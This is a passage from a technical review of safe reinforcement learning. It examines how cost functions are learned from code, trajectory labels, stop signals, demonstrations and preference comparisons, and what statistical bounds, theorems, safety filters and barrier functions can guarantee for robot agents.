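Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three offline algorithms, FISOR, LSPC and CAPS, and tested them on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They removed all unsafe data from the training sets and kept 100 unsafe transitions per task for the checks. The stated aim is zero cost, but the evaluation counts a policy as safe if its cost is at most 1 after being "scaled by 10", which presumably means divided by 10.

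Each entry below gives the normalised reward followed by the scaled cost.

| Task | FISOR | FISOR with PROCO | LSPC | LSPC with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 0.73, 5.70 | 0.35, 0.96 | 0.71, 3.10 | 0.21, 0.23 |
| Point Button 2 | 0.46, 14.69 | 0.08, 2.76 | 0.32, 10.04 | 0.14, 3.02 |
| Car Push 2 | 0.39, 8.04 | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 3.63 | 0.12, 1.30 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 1.03, 16.13 | 0.48, 0.00 | 1.03, 45.52 | 0.41, 0.00 |
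| Hopper Velocity | 0.07, 3.23 | 0.11, 0.07 | 0.08, 2.19 | 0.17, 5.86 |
| Walker2d Velocity | 0.15, 5.71 | 0.09, 0.58 | 0.80, 0.00 | 0.50, 2.08 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.50, 10.70 | 0.14, 0.60 | 0.38, 6.99 | 0.19, 1.44 |

The paper claims that PROCO improves safety by over 400%, although a cost can't fall by more than 100%. Its percentages match the drop in average cost multiplied by 100. For LSPC, the drop is $6.99 - 1.44 = 5.55$, which the paper reports as 555%. The claim therefore means that average cost fell by more than four times the safety threshold. In relative terms, PROCO cut average cost by 79% for LSPC, 86% for CAPS and 94% for FISOR.

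The effect is still large. The number of tasks with a safe policy rose from two to eight for LSPC, from one to 12 for CAPS and from none to 15 for FISOR. But average reward fell by between half and nearly three quarters. On Car Push 2, FISOR with PROCO earned barely more than the lowest reward in the data.

PROCO also made some policies less safe. On Walker2d, it raised the cost of LSPC from 0 to 2.08 and that of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83. Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO doesn't make safety worse by underestimating danger, but their theorem is about the estimates at recorded states and doesn't cover how the trained policy behaves.

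Mistakes in the written cost function can raise the average cost. With FISOR, the average was 0.60 when PROCO used both checks, 1.45 when it accepted the model's first attempt unchecked, and 1.51 when it omitted the instruction to be conservative.

### Labels on whole trajectories

Some rules are hard to write down. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole, which may be acceptable at low speed but not at high speed on a clear road. A person may be able to judge a recording of the drive even if they can't state a rule that covers every case.

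TraCeS learns from such verdicts without knowing which step caused a rejection. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the steps so far, assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the trajectory has not yet broken the rule. Training adjusts the factors until the products fit the labels.

A step that is common in accepted trajectories must get a factor near 1, because a lower factor would reduce the prediction for all of them. A step that occurs mainly in rejected trajectories can get a much lower factor. The product can never rise, which reflects the assumption that later behaviour can't undo a violation.

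The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, as in this invented example:

| Step | Factor | Probability of no violation so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so an ordinary constrained learner can use the result. The designer chooses the share $q$ of trajectories that should be acceptable, and the cost limit becomes $-\log q$, or about 0.105 for 90%. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability for a whole trajectory, the limit works because

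$$\log \mathbb{E}[\hat p\,] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\log \hat p\,] = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Big] \;\ge\; \log q,$$

where $\tilde c_t$ is the learned cost at step $t$. The first inequality can make the constraint much stricter than the designer asked for. Suppose the network predicts 1 for every acceptable trajectory and 0.01 for every unacceptable one. Each unacceptable trajectory then costs 4.6, and the limit of 0.105 allows only 2.3% of them instead of 10%.

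### How labels compare with the true cost

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 tasks in which a simulator labeled trajectories acceptable if their total extrinsic cost was at most 25. TraCeS had access to neither the cost function nor the threshold, while PPO-Lagrangian trained with both. Entries give average reward and extrinsic cost over eight runs.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost | TraCeS | Trajectories labelled |
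|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 46.6, 21.5 | 43.2, 16.2 | 5,830 |
| Car Circle 2 | 16.2, 28.3 | 15.2, 11.9 | 4,341 |
| Ant | 3,313, 14.4 | 2,885, 19.5 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008, 2.1 | 2,373, 22.4 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046, 29.1 | 1,611, 17.1 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682, 10.3 | 2,211, 24.1 | 5,735 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded 25 on five. That doesn't make the learned cost more accurate than the true one. PPO-Lagrangian's cost tends to oscillate around its limit, and TraCeS's stricter constraint may leave more room for error. TraCeS also earned less reward on 11 tasks.

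The target for TraCeS is that 90% of trajectories be acceptable, but the main tables report only the average cost, so they don't show whether it met that target. The average on Walker2d is 24.1, but many trajectories could still be above 25.

The labels are also more detailed than one verdict per trajectory. Most tasks had a label every 20 steps, and the shorter running tasks had one every five. Ant's episodes last 1,000 steps, so each trajectory had 50 labels, for a total of about 233,000. A person could supply all 50 at once by marking the 20-step stretch in which the trajectory became unacceptable, but would still have to watch 4,657 episodes. These counts exclude the labelled data that Low and colleagues used to pretrain the network.

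With the number of labelled trajectories reduced to 1,000 per task, TraCeS still kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, though its reward on Walker2d fell by a quarter. Labels given only at the end of an episode worked less reliably. With 5,000 of them, the average cost was 16.6 on Ant but 50.8 on HalfCheetah.

Low and colleagues also randomly flipped some of the labels in a set of 1,000 trajectories. On Hopper, the average cost rose from 18.0 with correct labels to 33.9 with 5% flipped and 49.0 with 20% flipped. On AntRun, flipping 20% raised the cost only from 23.0 to 25.8 but reduced the reward from 494 to 310. Random labelling errors can therefore make an agent less safe or too cautious, depending on the task.

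If a reviewer always overlooked the same danger, TraCeS would learn from those consistent labels that the danger is acceptable, and more labels from the same reviewer wouldn't help.

The evidence from real human labels is limited. A person watched 100 trajectories per run and marked whether the simulated HalfCheetah robot fell within 150 steps. Agents trained with TraCeS then stayed upright in 20 of 30 test episodes, compared with 15 of 30 for RLSF, an earlier method for learning costs from feedback.

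### Spreading a stop signal backwards

TraCeS repeatedly collects labels on the agent's latest behaviour. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed dataset instead. A person or an automatic monitor stops each episode at the first unsafe step, so each unsafe episode has one labelled step, and the earlier mistakes that led to it are unlabelled.

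Their method trains a recurrent network to predict, from the trajectory so far, whether the episode will end in a stop. The cost of a step is how much it raises the prediction. A correction at the last step makes the total cost exactly 1 for a stopped episode and 0 for any other. The table applies this to two invented episodes.

| Step | Stopped episode: prediction | Stopped episode: cost | Near miss: prediction | Near miss: cost |
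|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| **Total** | | **1.0** | | **0** |

In the near miss, the agent receives a positive cost for getting into danger and a negative cost that cancels it for getting out. Costs could also cancel under the signed distance cost that He and colleagues tried, but here that doesn't create a loophole, because the total depends on whether a stop occurred. If the expected total is zero, no stops occur.

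Gelo and colleagues use this property to prove that redistribution doesn't change which policies meet the limit or which of them is best, however poor the network's predictions are. It does change how early the learner gets a signal.

The proof sums costs without discounting, but the learner in the experiments discounts them. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving half of a cost of 1 from step 100 to step 50 raises its discounted value from 0.37 to 0.49. The equivalence is therefore only approximate in practice, and redistributing cost to earlier steps makes the limit somewhat stricter.

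The totals are also only as accurate as the stops. If a monitor misses a dangerous episode, its costs add up to zero.

The experiments used a highway driving simulator and a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a spherical region, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. An automatic monitor supplied the stop signals. Gelo and colleagues report that violation rates fell roughly fivefold, with no statistically significant loss of reward. They compared their method with training on the raw stop signal, with a classifier of unsafe steps and with a learner that ignored safety. None of the learners was given the true cost of every step, so the comparison can't show how much cost information the stop signal leaves out.

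The paper concludes that stop signals are enough for safe offline learning. This seems too strong, since a fivefold reduction in violations still leaves some, and the tests cover only two simulated tasks.

Errors in the stop feedback did limited harm. Gelo and colleagues moved the marked step by up to 15 steps in one test and flipped the safety labels of 20% of trajectories in another. These errors raised violation rates less with redistribution than with the raw signal or the classifier.

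A subtler error can occur even when every label is correct. As Gelo and colleagues acknowledge, the network learns what tends to precede a stop, not what causes it. If recorded drivers usually brake hard just before a collision, hard braking predicts a stop, so the network assigns it a cost. The agent might then learn to avoid braking in an emergency. TraCeS is open to the same error because it also identifies unsafe steps by which ones occur in rejected trajectories.

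### Why demonstrations leave the constraint open

A cost can also come from expert demonstrations. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the constraints an expert was following from the expert's trajectories and a known reward. Reward that the expert gave up is evidence of a constraint. For example, if a delivery robot's operator always takes a ten-minute route when a six-minute one exists, something on the shorter route is probably forbidden.

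*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes the usual procedure as alternating between two steps. The first adjusts the constraints so that the expert's behaviour has a low cost and other policies have a high one. The second trains a policy under the adjusted constraints. These steps resemble AutoCost's outer and inner loops, but the first step compares the agent with an expert instead of counting violations.

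Usually, many different constraints fit the same demonstrations. Suppose only one route is shorter than the expert's, and it crosses three squares that the expert never enters. Forbidding any one, two or all three of those squares would explain the detour, which gives seven possible explanations. If there are also ten squares elsewhere that the expert had no reason to visit, each could be forbidden or allowed without changing the best route, so the number of explanations grows to $7 \times 2^{10} = 7{,}168$.

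Researchers typically look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. They approximate it, because finding the exact set is intractable when there are many candidate constraints. The smallest set leaves out any danger that the expert avoided without losing reward. If one of the ten other squares is the top of a staircase, the method will treat it as safe, and a robot with a different delivery address may drive over it.

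Another approach avoids listing constraints. It trains a function $\phi(s,a)$ to estimate the probability that a step is safe, judged by how closely it resembles the demonstrations, and gives the whole trajectory a cost of

$$C(\tau) = 1 - \prod_{(s,a) \in \tau} \phi(s,a).$$

Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that this can make an agent very conservative, because one unfamiliar step can push the cost of the whole trajectory close to 1. Length alone has a similar effect. A trajectory of 100 steps, each with a 0.99 probability of being safe, has a cost of 0.63. They also note the opposite risk, that a high reward can lead an agent to take steps that $\phi$ rates at about 0.5.

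Their own method, SafeQIL, makes the judgement at each step. In states that resemble the demonstrations, the agent receives the task reward. In other states it receives a penalty instead, so it has a reason to return to familiar ground. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a demonstrated one, by adding the loss

$$\big(\max\{Q(s,a),\, \hat Q\} - \hat Q\big)^2,$$

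where $\hat Q$ is the estimated value at the most similar demonstrated state. If that value is 8 and the agent estimates 12 for an untried shortcut, the loss is 16 and training lowers the estimate. If the agent estimates 6, the loss is zero.

SafeQIL doesn't produce a separate cost function, so a designer couldn't extract one to score candidates in an outer loop. The part that recognises demonstrated states could perhaps serve as a rough safety test, but it would measure familiarity, so a safe route that no expert used would count as a violation.

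An expert's mistakes affect these methods in different ways. If a demonstration crosses the edge of a hazard, SafeQIL may learn to treat that spot as safe, while a method whose constraints must permit every demonstration would have to allow it. If an expert takes a detour out of habit, inverse constrained reinforcement learning may infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. A few trajectories marked as unacceptable would help, because they directly show that some unvisited states are dangerous.

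### Comparing two answers

People often find it easier to compare two answers from a language model than to score one. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) uses such comparisons to train a cost model. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and say which is more harmful. They judge helpfulness separately, and those judgements train a reward model.

The cost model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

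$$P(A \text{ is judged more harmful than } B) = \sigma\big(C(A) - C(B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $C$ is the learned cost. Costs of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88, and so do costs of 1 and −1. Adding the same amount to every cost changes no prediction, so comparisons alone can rank answers by harm but can't show where harm begins.

Safe RLHF therefore also asks whether each answer is harmful in itself. If $A$ is the answer judged more harmful, the training loss for a pair is

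$$-\log \sigma\big(C(A) - C(B)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_A C(A)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_B C(B)\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The last two terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. A constrained learner then maximises the reward while limiting the average cost.

Random disagreement between annotators mostly shrinks the differences between costs. If everyone agrees that one answer is worse but 10% of the comparisons are recorded backwards, the ranking is still correct. The best-fitting difference is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, whereas without those errors it would keep growing.

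Errors in the harm labels can change whether an answer counts as safe. If 40% of annotators call an answer harmful, fitting the label terms alone gives a cost of $\log(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.4, and the answer counts as safe. The model therefore treats a harmful answer as safe when the harm is obvious only to a minority of annotators, such as those with medical training.

Negative costs also weaken the constraint. If the average cost must not exceed zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. A designer can leave a margin by setting the limit below zero, or can stop harmless answers from offsetting a harmful one by replacing negative costs with zero before averaging.

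## What can a learned cost guarantee?

He and colleagues support their claim of zero violations by measuring trained agents. A test with no violations is evidence of safety, but a policy with a low violation rate can also pass by luck. Mathematical guarantees avoid that problem, but they require assumptions about the learner, the environment or the robot.

### Zero in a test

Suppose a finished policy violates the rule in a fraction $p$ of episodes. If episodes are independent, $n$ of them contain no violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

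$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes 30 test episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is 9.5%. A policy with a higher violation rate would complete all 30 without a violation less than one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

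The bound is higher if the same test was also used to choose the policy. Suppose 50 candidates all have the same violation rate $p$. The chance that at least one passes is at most $50(1-p)^n$, so keeping that chance to 5% requires $(1-p)^n = 0.001$, which gives $p \approx 6.9/n$. AutoCost made its final choice from all 350 candidates in its seven stages, for which the same calculation gives about $8.9/n$.

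| Clean episodes | One policy | Chosen from 50 | Chosen from 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% | 0.88% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.023% | 0.030% |

These are upper bounds, so the true rates may be much lower.

He and colleagues do not state how many episodes each score is based on. Their learners collected 30,000 steps per iteration, which is 30 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps, the usual length in Safety Gym. If each agent's score came from one such batch, a candidate whose two agents both passed had completed 60 episodes without a violation. After accounting for the choice among 350 candidates, the upper bound on the two agents' average violation rate would be about 14%.

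A training curve that stays at zero violations adds evidence. A hundred consecutive batches without a violation would make 3,000 episodes, which would bound the violation rate at about 0.1%. But the policy changes after every batch, so this bound applies to the average violation rate of the hundred policies, not to the rate of the last one.

A designer can remove the selection effect by testing the winner on episodes that weren't used to choose it. The first column of the table then applies, if the designer fixes the number of episodes in advance. Testing finalists one after another until one passes would reintroduce the selection effect. With three finalists, the bound is about $4.1/n$.

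A fresh test is practical in simulation. Thirty thousand episodes of 1,000 steps take 30 million steps, three times as many as one MICE training run. By comparison, AutoCost's search needed 700 training runs. A physical robot that acts 60 times a second would need about 139 hours for the same test, plus the time to reset it between episodes.

Even a large test of one policy gives limited information about a cost function, because a designer who reuses the function trains a new policy with it. The sample size for judging the function is therefore the number of training runs. He et al. trained five agents with each learner in each setting. If none of the five has violations, the 95% upper bound on the share of future runs that would end in an unsafe policy is $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. Lowering that bound below 10% would take 29 runs without violations. Until then, it is safer to test every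 new policy separately.

All of these bounds assume that the test episodes resemble the ones the agent will face once deployed. Safety Gym draws a new layout for each episode, so the episodes of a fixed policy are independent. But testing on 30,000 simulated layouts gives no bound on how often the same robot would hit something in a real kitchen.

### What the theorems behind MICE cover

Two of the theorems in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* bear on what MICE, which computes an intrinsic cost from remembered violations, can guarantee. One limits how much extrinsic cost the agent can incur after an update:

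$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is the CPO bound minus $I$, the new policy's expected discounted intrinsic cost. $\varphi$ is the size of the trust region, and $\epsilon$ is again the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage.

Suppose that $\epsilon$ is only 0.01. That could mean, for example, that in the worst state the new actions add one chance in a hundred of a single unsafe step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varphi = 0.01$, the values that MICE uses, the last term is

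$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{0.01^2} \approx 14.$$

With an indicator cost, an agent that committed a violation on every step would have a discounted cost of 100, so 14 corresponds to violations on 14% of steps. The usual budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 corresponds to about 2.5. When the limit is zero and there is little intrinsic cost to subtract, the theorem therefore allows several times more violations than that budget.

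A smaller trust region would tighten the bound, but slowly, because the last term depends on the square root of $\varphi$. Reducing that term from 14 to 0.1 would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller, and training would take far more updates.

The theorem doesn't establish that MICE is less likely than CPO to exceed the limit. Shiqing Gao and colleagues infer this from MICE's smaller upper bound on cost, but a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a lower cost, and the theorem contains no probabilities. The gap between the two bounds also shrinks during training, because MICE reduces the weight of its intrinsic cost towards zero.

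The proof also has a gap. The theorem defines $I$ using the states the new policy visits, but the proof calculates it using the states the old policy visited. If the new policy moves towards remembered dangers, its intrinsic cost is higher than the value used in the proof, so the theorem subtracts more than the proof supports. Correcting for the change in visited states would add another term of the same form as the last one and loosen the bound again.

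A similar bound holds for AutoCost when the learner is CPO. Applying CPO's own bound to the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic costs, and moving the intrinsic part to the other side, gives

$$J_{ex}(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d - J_{in}(\pi_{k+1}) + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_{sum}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This version avoids the gap because the intrinsic cost is already part of what CPO constrains. However, $\epsilon_{sum}$ now includes changes in intrinsic cost, which rises steeply near a hazard. If $\epsilon_{sum}$ were 0.1, the last term would be 140, more than the indicator cost of a policy that violates the constraint at every step. Both bounds, like CPO's original, apply only to exact updates. PPO-Lagrangian doesn't enforce the limit at each update, so it has no comparable bound.

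The other theorem shows that the cost critic's estimates converge to the true extrinsic costs with probability one, under several conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, with a separate table entry for each state-action pair. The agent must try every pair infinitely often, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace.

The proof relies on the table storing each estimate in a separate entry. Apart from the intrinsic cost, which has to fade to zero, each new target for an entry has an expected error of at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the table, so repeated updates shrink the errors. A neural network has no separate entries, so an update that improves its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others and may make some of them worse.

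A robot's position and speed also vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states. Rounding the readings doesn't help much, because eight lidar readings with ten levels each already give 100 million combinations. MICE trained for 10 million steps, so it could have visited at most about a tenth of them.

The requirement to try every state-action pair infinitely often also conflicts with safety. Some pairs are dangerous actions in dangerous states, so an agent that met the theorem's conditions would keep causing violations for as long as it learned. The theorem concerns the accuracy of the critic, not the behaviour of the policy. Shiqing Gao and colleagues take it to guarantee that MICE satisfies its constraints, but that would need a further argument.

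### Safety while the agent is learning

AutoCost offers no safety during the search. None of the 50 candidates in its first stage reached zero violations, so each had at least one agent that still broke the rule after training converged. The agents presumably committed many more violations earlier in training.

The search also depends on those violations. If no agent ever caused one, every candidate would get the same safety score. Preventing violations to make the search safe would therefore remove the information it uses, so the search should be run in a simulator.

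An agent that must learn on real equipment needs a different kind of method. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a policy known to be safe but not very good. Engineers can obtain this prior policy from a simulator or recorded data. SOOPER lets a second policy, still in training, control the robot as long as the prior policy could take over without exceeding the cost budget.

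At each step $t$, SOOPER checks whether

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

The sum is the cost so far. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the robot took the proposed action and then followed the prior policy. If the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 3, an action with an estimated further cost of 1.5 after discounting passes the check. If that estimate were 2.5, the action would fail and the robot would follow the prior policy instead.

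The estimate comes from a learned model of how the robot moves, plus a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. Early in training, uncertainty is high and the prior policy often takes over. As the robot collects data, the penalty shrinks and the prior policy takes over less often.

The new policy does its riskier experiments inside the learned model, where a crash does no damage. In the model, a run ends whenever the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would then have earned. This gives the agent an incentive to find safe behaviour that earns more. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations encourages it to collect data that would give it more options.

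Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. They also prove that the average reward lost per episode, compared with always using the best policy, shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

The proofs assume Gaussian noise in the robot's movements and a prior policy that is safe. The true dynamics must lie within the model's stated margin of error and be smooth enough to learn from limited data. The dynamics, reward and cost must also change at rates with known upper limits. An indicator cost violates this last condition because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, but a cost based on depth inside the hazard, like the one He and colleagues use, rises gradually from the edge.

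The practical version replaces the proven margins with the disagreement among several neural networks, so its safety on a real task must again be measured. In tests on five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy under altered dynamics and then continued training under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within its budget on all five tasks and matched or beat the reward of the competing methods that stayed within theirs.

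They then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which acted 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five training runs, the car stayed within its average cost budget throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the prior policy. This is much better evidence for learning on real equipment than any available for AutoCost, though it comes from one car and one course.

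SOOPER's guarantee isn't useful when the budget is zero. Costs can't be negative, so the left-hand side of the check can never be below zero, and the prior policy would act at every step. With a small positive budget, discounting still allows late violations. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at step 500 counts as only 0.007, so a budget of 0.01 would allow one such violation in every episode. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability constraints on particular states to future work.

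A designer could combine the two approaches by running AutoCost in a simulator, using the resulting cost function to train a cautious policy, and giving that policy to SOOPER as its prior. But someone would first have to establish that the policy is safe on the real robot, and a lack of safety violations in the simulator would not be enough to show that.

### Safety at every step

Limits on expected cost are weaker than safety at every step, as Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, point out. The two coincide only when a policy strictly meets a limit of zero. Control engineers instead often use a barrier function, $h$, which is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The robot must choose actions so that

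$$h(s_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

If $h$ starts at or below zero, the right-hand side is also at or below zero, so the next state is safe. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Engineers call this property forward invariance. The guarantee holds for each trajectory, not just on average over episodes.

For example, a robot at position $x$ is moving along a line towards a hazard that begins at position 2, with $h = x - 2$ and $\eta = 0.5$. At position 1, $h$ is −1 and must be at most −0.5 after the next step, so the robot may advance by at most 0.5. From position 1.5 it may advance by at most 0.25. It can keep approaching the hazard but never enters it.

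A safety filter enforces the condition on a learned policy. If the policy proposes a step of 0.3 from position 1, the filter leaves it alone. If the policy proposes 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.5, the closest action that meets the condition. For a robot that moves continuously according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, a common filter solves

$$\min_u \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \le -\alpha(h(x)).$$

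Here $u_\pi$ is the action the policy proposes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. $L_f h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change without any action, and $L_g h$ is the effect of the action on that rate. Computers can solve such a problem quickly, but calculating $L_f h$ and $L_g h$ requires $f$ and $g$, which together model how the robot moves.

Errors in that model can defeat the filter. Suppose the floor slopes slightly, so that the robot on the line slides forward by an extra 0.1 at each step. The filter knows nothing of the slope and still permits steps of $0.5(2-x)$. If the policy always tries to go forward, the robot's position follows

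$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,(2 - x_t) + 0.1,$$

and settles at 2.2, inside the hazard. A filter that allowed for a slide of up to 0.1 would subtract 0.1 from every permitted step and keep the robot out. But the designer would have to know that limit.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build such limits into the definition of a safe action:

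$$\mathcal{A}_s(s) = \{a : \mathcal{S}_{next}(s,a) \subseteq \mathcal{S}_s\}.$$

$\mathcal{S}_s$ is the set of safe states, and $\mathcal{S}_{next}(s,a)$ contains every state the action could lead to, given the uncertainty. An action is safe only if all of those states are safe. A filter that always picks from the set of safe actions $\mathcal{A}_s$ is safe by construction. Reachability analysis encloses the possible next states in a simple shape. A loose enclosure includes states that can't occur, so the filter forbids some actions that would have been safe.

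The guarantee also requires that from every safe state, at least one safe action is available at that step and at every later step. Momentum makes this harder to satisfy. A robot that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 0.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but about 1.1 metres from 3. If it is 0.6 metres from a hazard, it can stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one. A correct safe set must therefore exclude the higher-speed state, even though the robot has not reached the hazard yet.

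That example also shows why IC4SRL is not a barrier function. The AutoCost paper observes that IC4SRL's heatmap resembles those of neural barrier functions, which other researchers train from examples of safe and unsafe regions. Both assign higher values near a hazard. But IC4SRL takes only lidar readings as input, so it assigns the same cost to both robots in the example. For any robot that can't stop within one step, a function of position alone can't satisfy the barrier condition. The AutoCost search also checks only whether trained agents caused violations, not whether the cost function satisfies this condition.

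Filters rely on dynamics models or other prior knowledge, which He and colleagues consider an unrealistic requirement in practice and give as a reason not to use them. In 2021 the same three researchers published a filter called ISSA, which guarantees zero violations even during learning but needs a perfect prediction of the next step. Their objection is weaker for robots whose movements engineers already understand. Walter and colleagues also note that engineers can identify a model from data, although finding a barrier function for a complex system remains difficult.

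Filters have problems even with a good model. Kushwaha and Biron list feasibility and deadlock among the open problems. A filter is infeasible when no action satisfies all its conditions, which may happen when a robot is between two moving obstacles. In a deadlock, the robot stays safe but stops making progress. For example, if a goal lies directly behind a hazard and the policy always proposes going straight ahead, the filter slows the robot almost to a halt in front of the hazard, where it stays.

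A policy trained without the filter has no incentive to learn a way around it. Walter and colleagues warn that adding a filter only at deployment can make a policy perform worse or fail, because the policy may rely on actions that the filter forbids. They instead train with the filter in place. On three simulated control tasks, their agents learned at least as quickly and performed at least as well as agents trained without safety restrictions.

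A learned cost might help here, because an agent trained to avoid hazards should propose fewer actions that a filter has to change. The cost could shape the agent's route while the filter provides the guarantee. He and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### When the violation test is wrong

Every guarantee so far, including PROCO's theorems, takes the definition of a violation as given. If the extrinsic cost omits a hazard, a search can make the agent less safe, because it may find policies that avoid the recorded hazard by incurring the omitted one.

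Suppose a warehouse robot has to get past a machine. The extrinsic cost is 1 for an episode in which the robot enters the marked zone around the machine. Nobody has included a patch of wet floor nearby, where the robot falls over on 5% of crossings. In this invented example, it has three routes:

| Route | Return | Recorded violations | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge of the zone | 20 | 4% | 0% |
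| Across the wet patch | 18 | 0% | 5% |
| Over open floor | 15 | 0% | 0% |

With no intrinsic cost, the agent takes the edge route and sometimes strays into the zone. One candidate cost adds a narrow border around the zone, which penalizes the edge route, so the agent crosses the wet patch instead. Another adds a border wide enough to cover the wet patch too, so the agent crosses open floor.

Both candidates have an extrinsic cost of zero, so AutoCost's final rule chooses the one with the higher reward, and that one sends the robot across the wet patch. The recorded violation rate has fallen from 4% to zero, but the share of trips ending in an accident has risen from 4% to 5%.

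A search over many candidates makes this outcome more likely. Suppose only one in ten of the candidates with zero recorded violations leads to the wet patch, and the rest lead to open floor. If the search finds 20 such candidates, the chance that at least one leads to the patch is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Any that does will earn more reward than those that lead to open floor, so the search has an 88% chance of selecting a candidate that leads to the patch.

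More test episodes don't help if they use the same test. Thirty thousand episodes with no recorded zone entries would show that the robot rarely enters the zone, but would provide no information about falls. A barrier function that describes only the zone would never stop the robot from crossing the patch. IC4SRL's network also couldn't learn to avoid the patch itself, because its only inputs are lidar readings of the hazards that the simulator marks.

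MICE has the same weakness, because its memory stores only states with a positive extrinsic cost. Shiqing Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy, and suggest storing a state when its expected future cost is high. That would smooth out random errors, but it can't recover a hazard that always has a cost of zero, because a sum of zeros is still zero.

A cautious cost may still cover some omissions by accident, as the wider border did in the warehouse. The reward rule then eliminated that border, but a designer could prefer the more cautious candidate.

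Whether caution helps in general depends on where the omitted hazards are. In an arena of 4 by 4 metres with eight circular hazards of radius 0.2 metres, an intrinsic cost that keeps the robot at least 0.4 metres from each centre creates a 0.2-metre border around each hazard. If the borders don't overlap, they cover about 3 of the 15 square metres of floor outside the hazards. An omitted hazard at a random point on that floor therefore has a 20% chance of lying inside a border, where the robot no longer goes.

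But the robot still spends its time somewhere. If it previously spread its time evenly over the 15 square metres and now spreads it over 12, it visits each remaining spot 25% more often. Its average exposure to a randomly placed hazard is

$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$$

times what it was before. The border has made no difference on average. It helps if omitted hazards tend to lie close to recorded ones, as oil might near a machine. It does harm if they lie elsewhere, for example along the walls, because the robot now spends more time there.

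Being cautious about a robot's position also does little to help when the learned cost function omits other kinds of danger. A robot can stay well away from every marked hazard and still drive too fast for the people around it or press too hard on an object.

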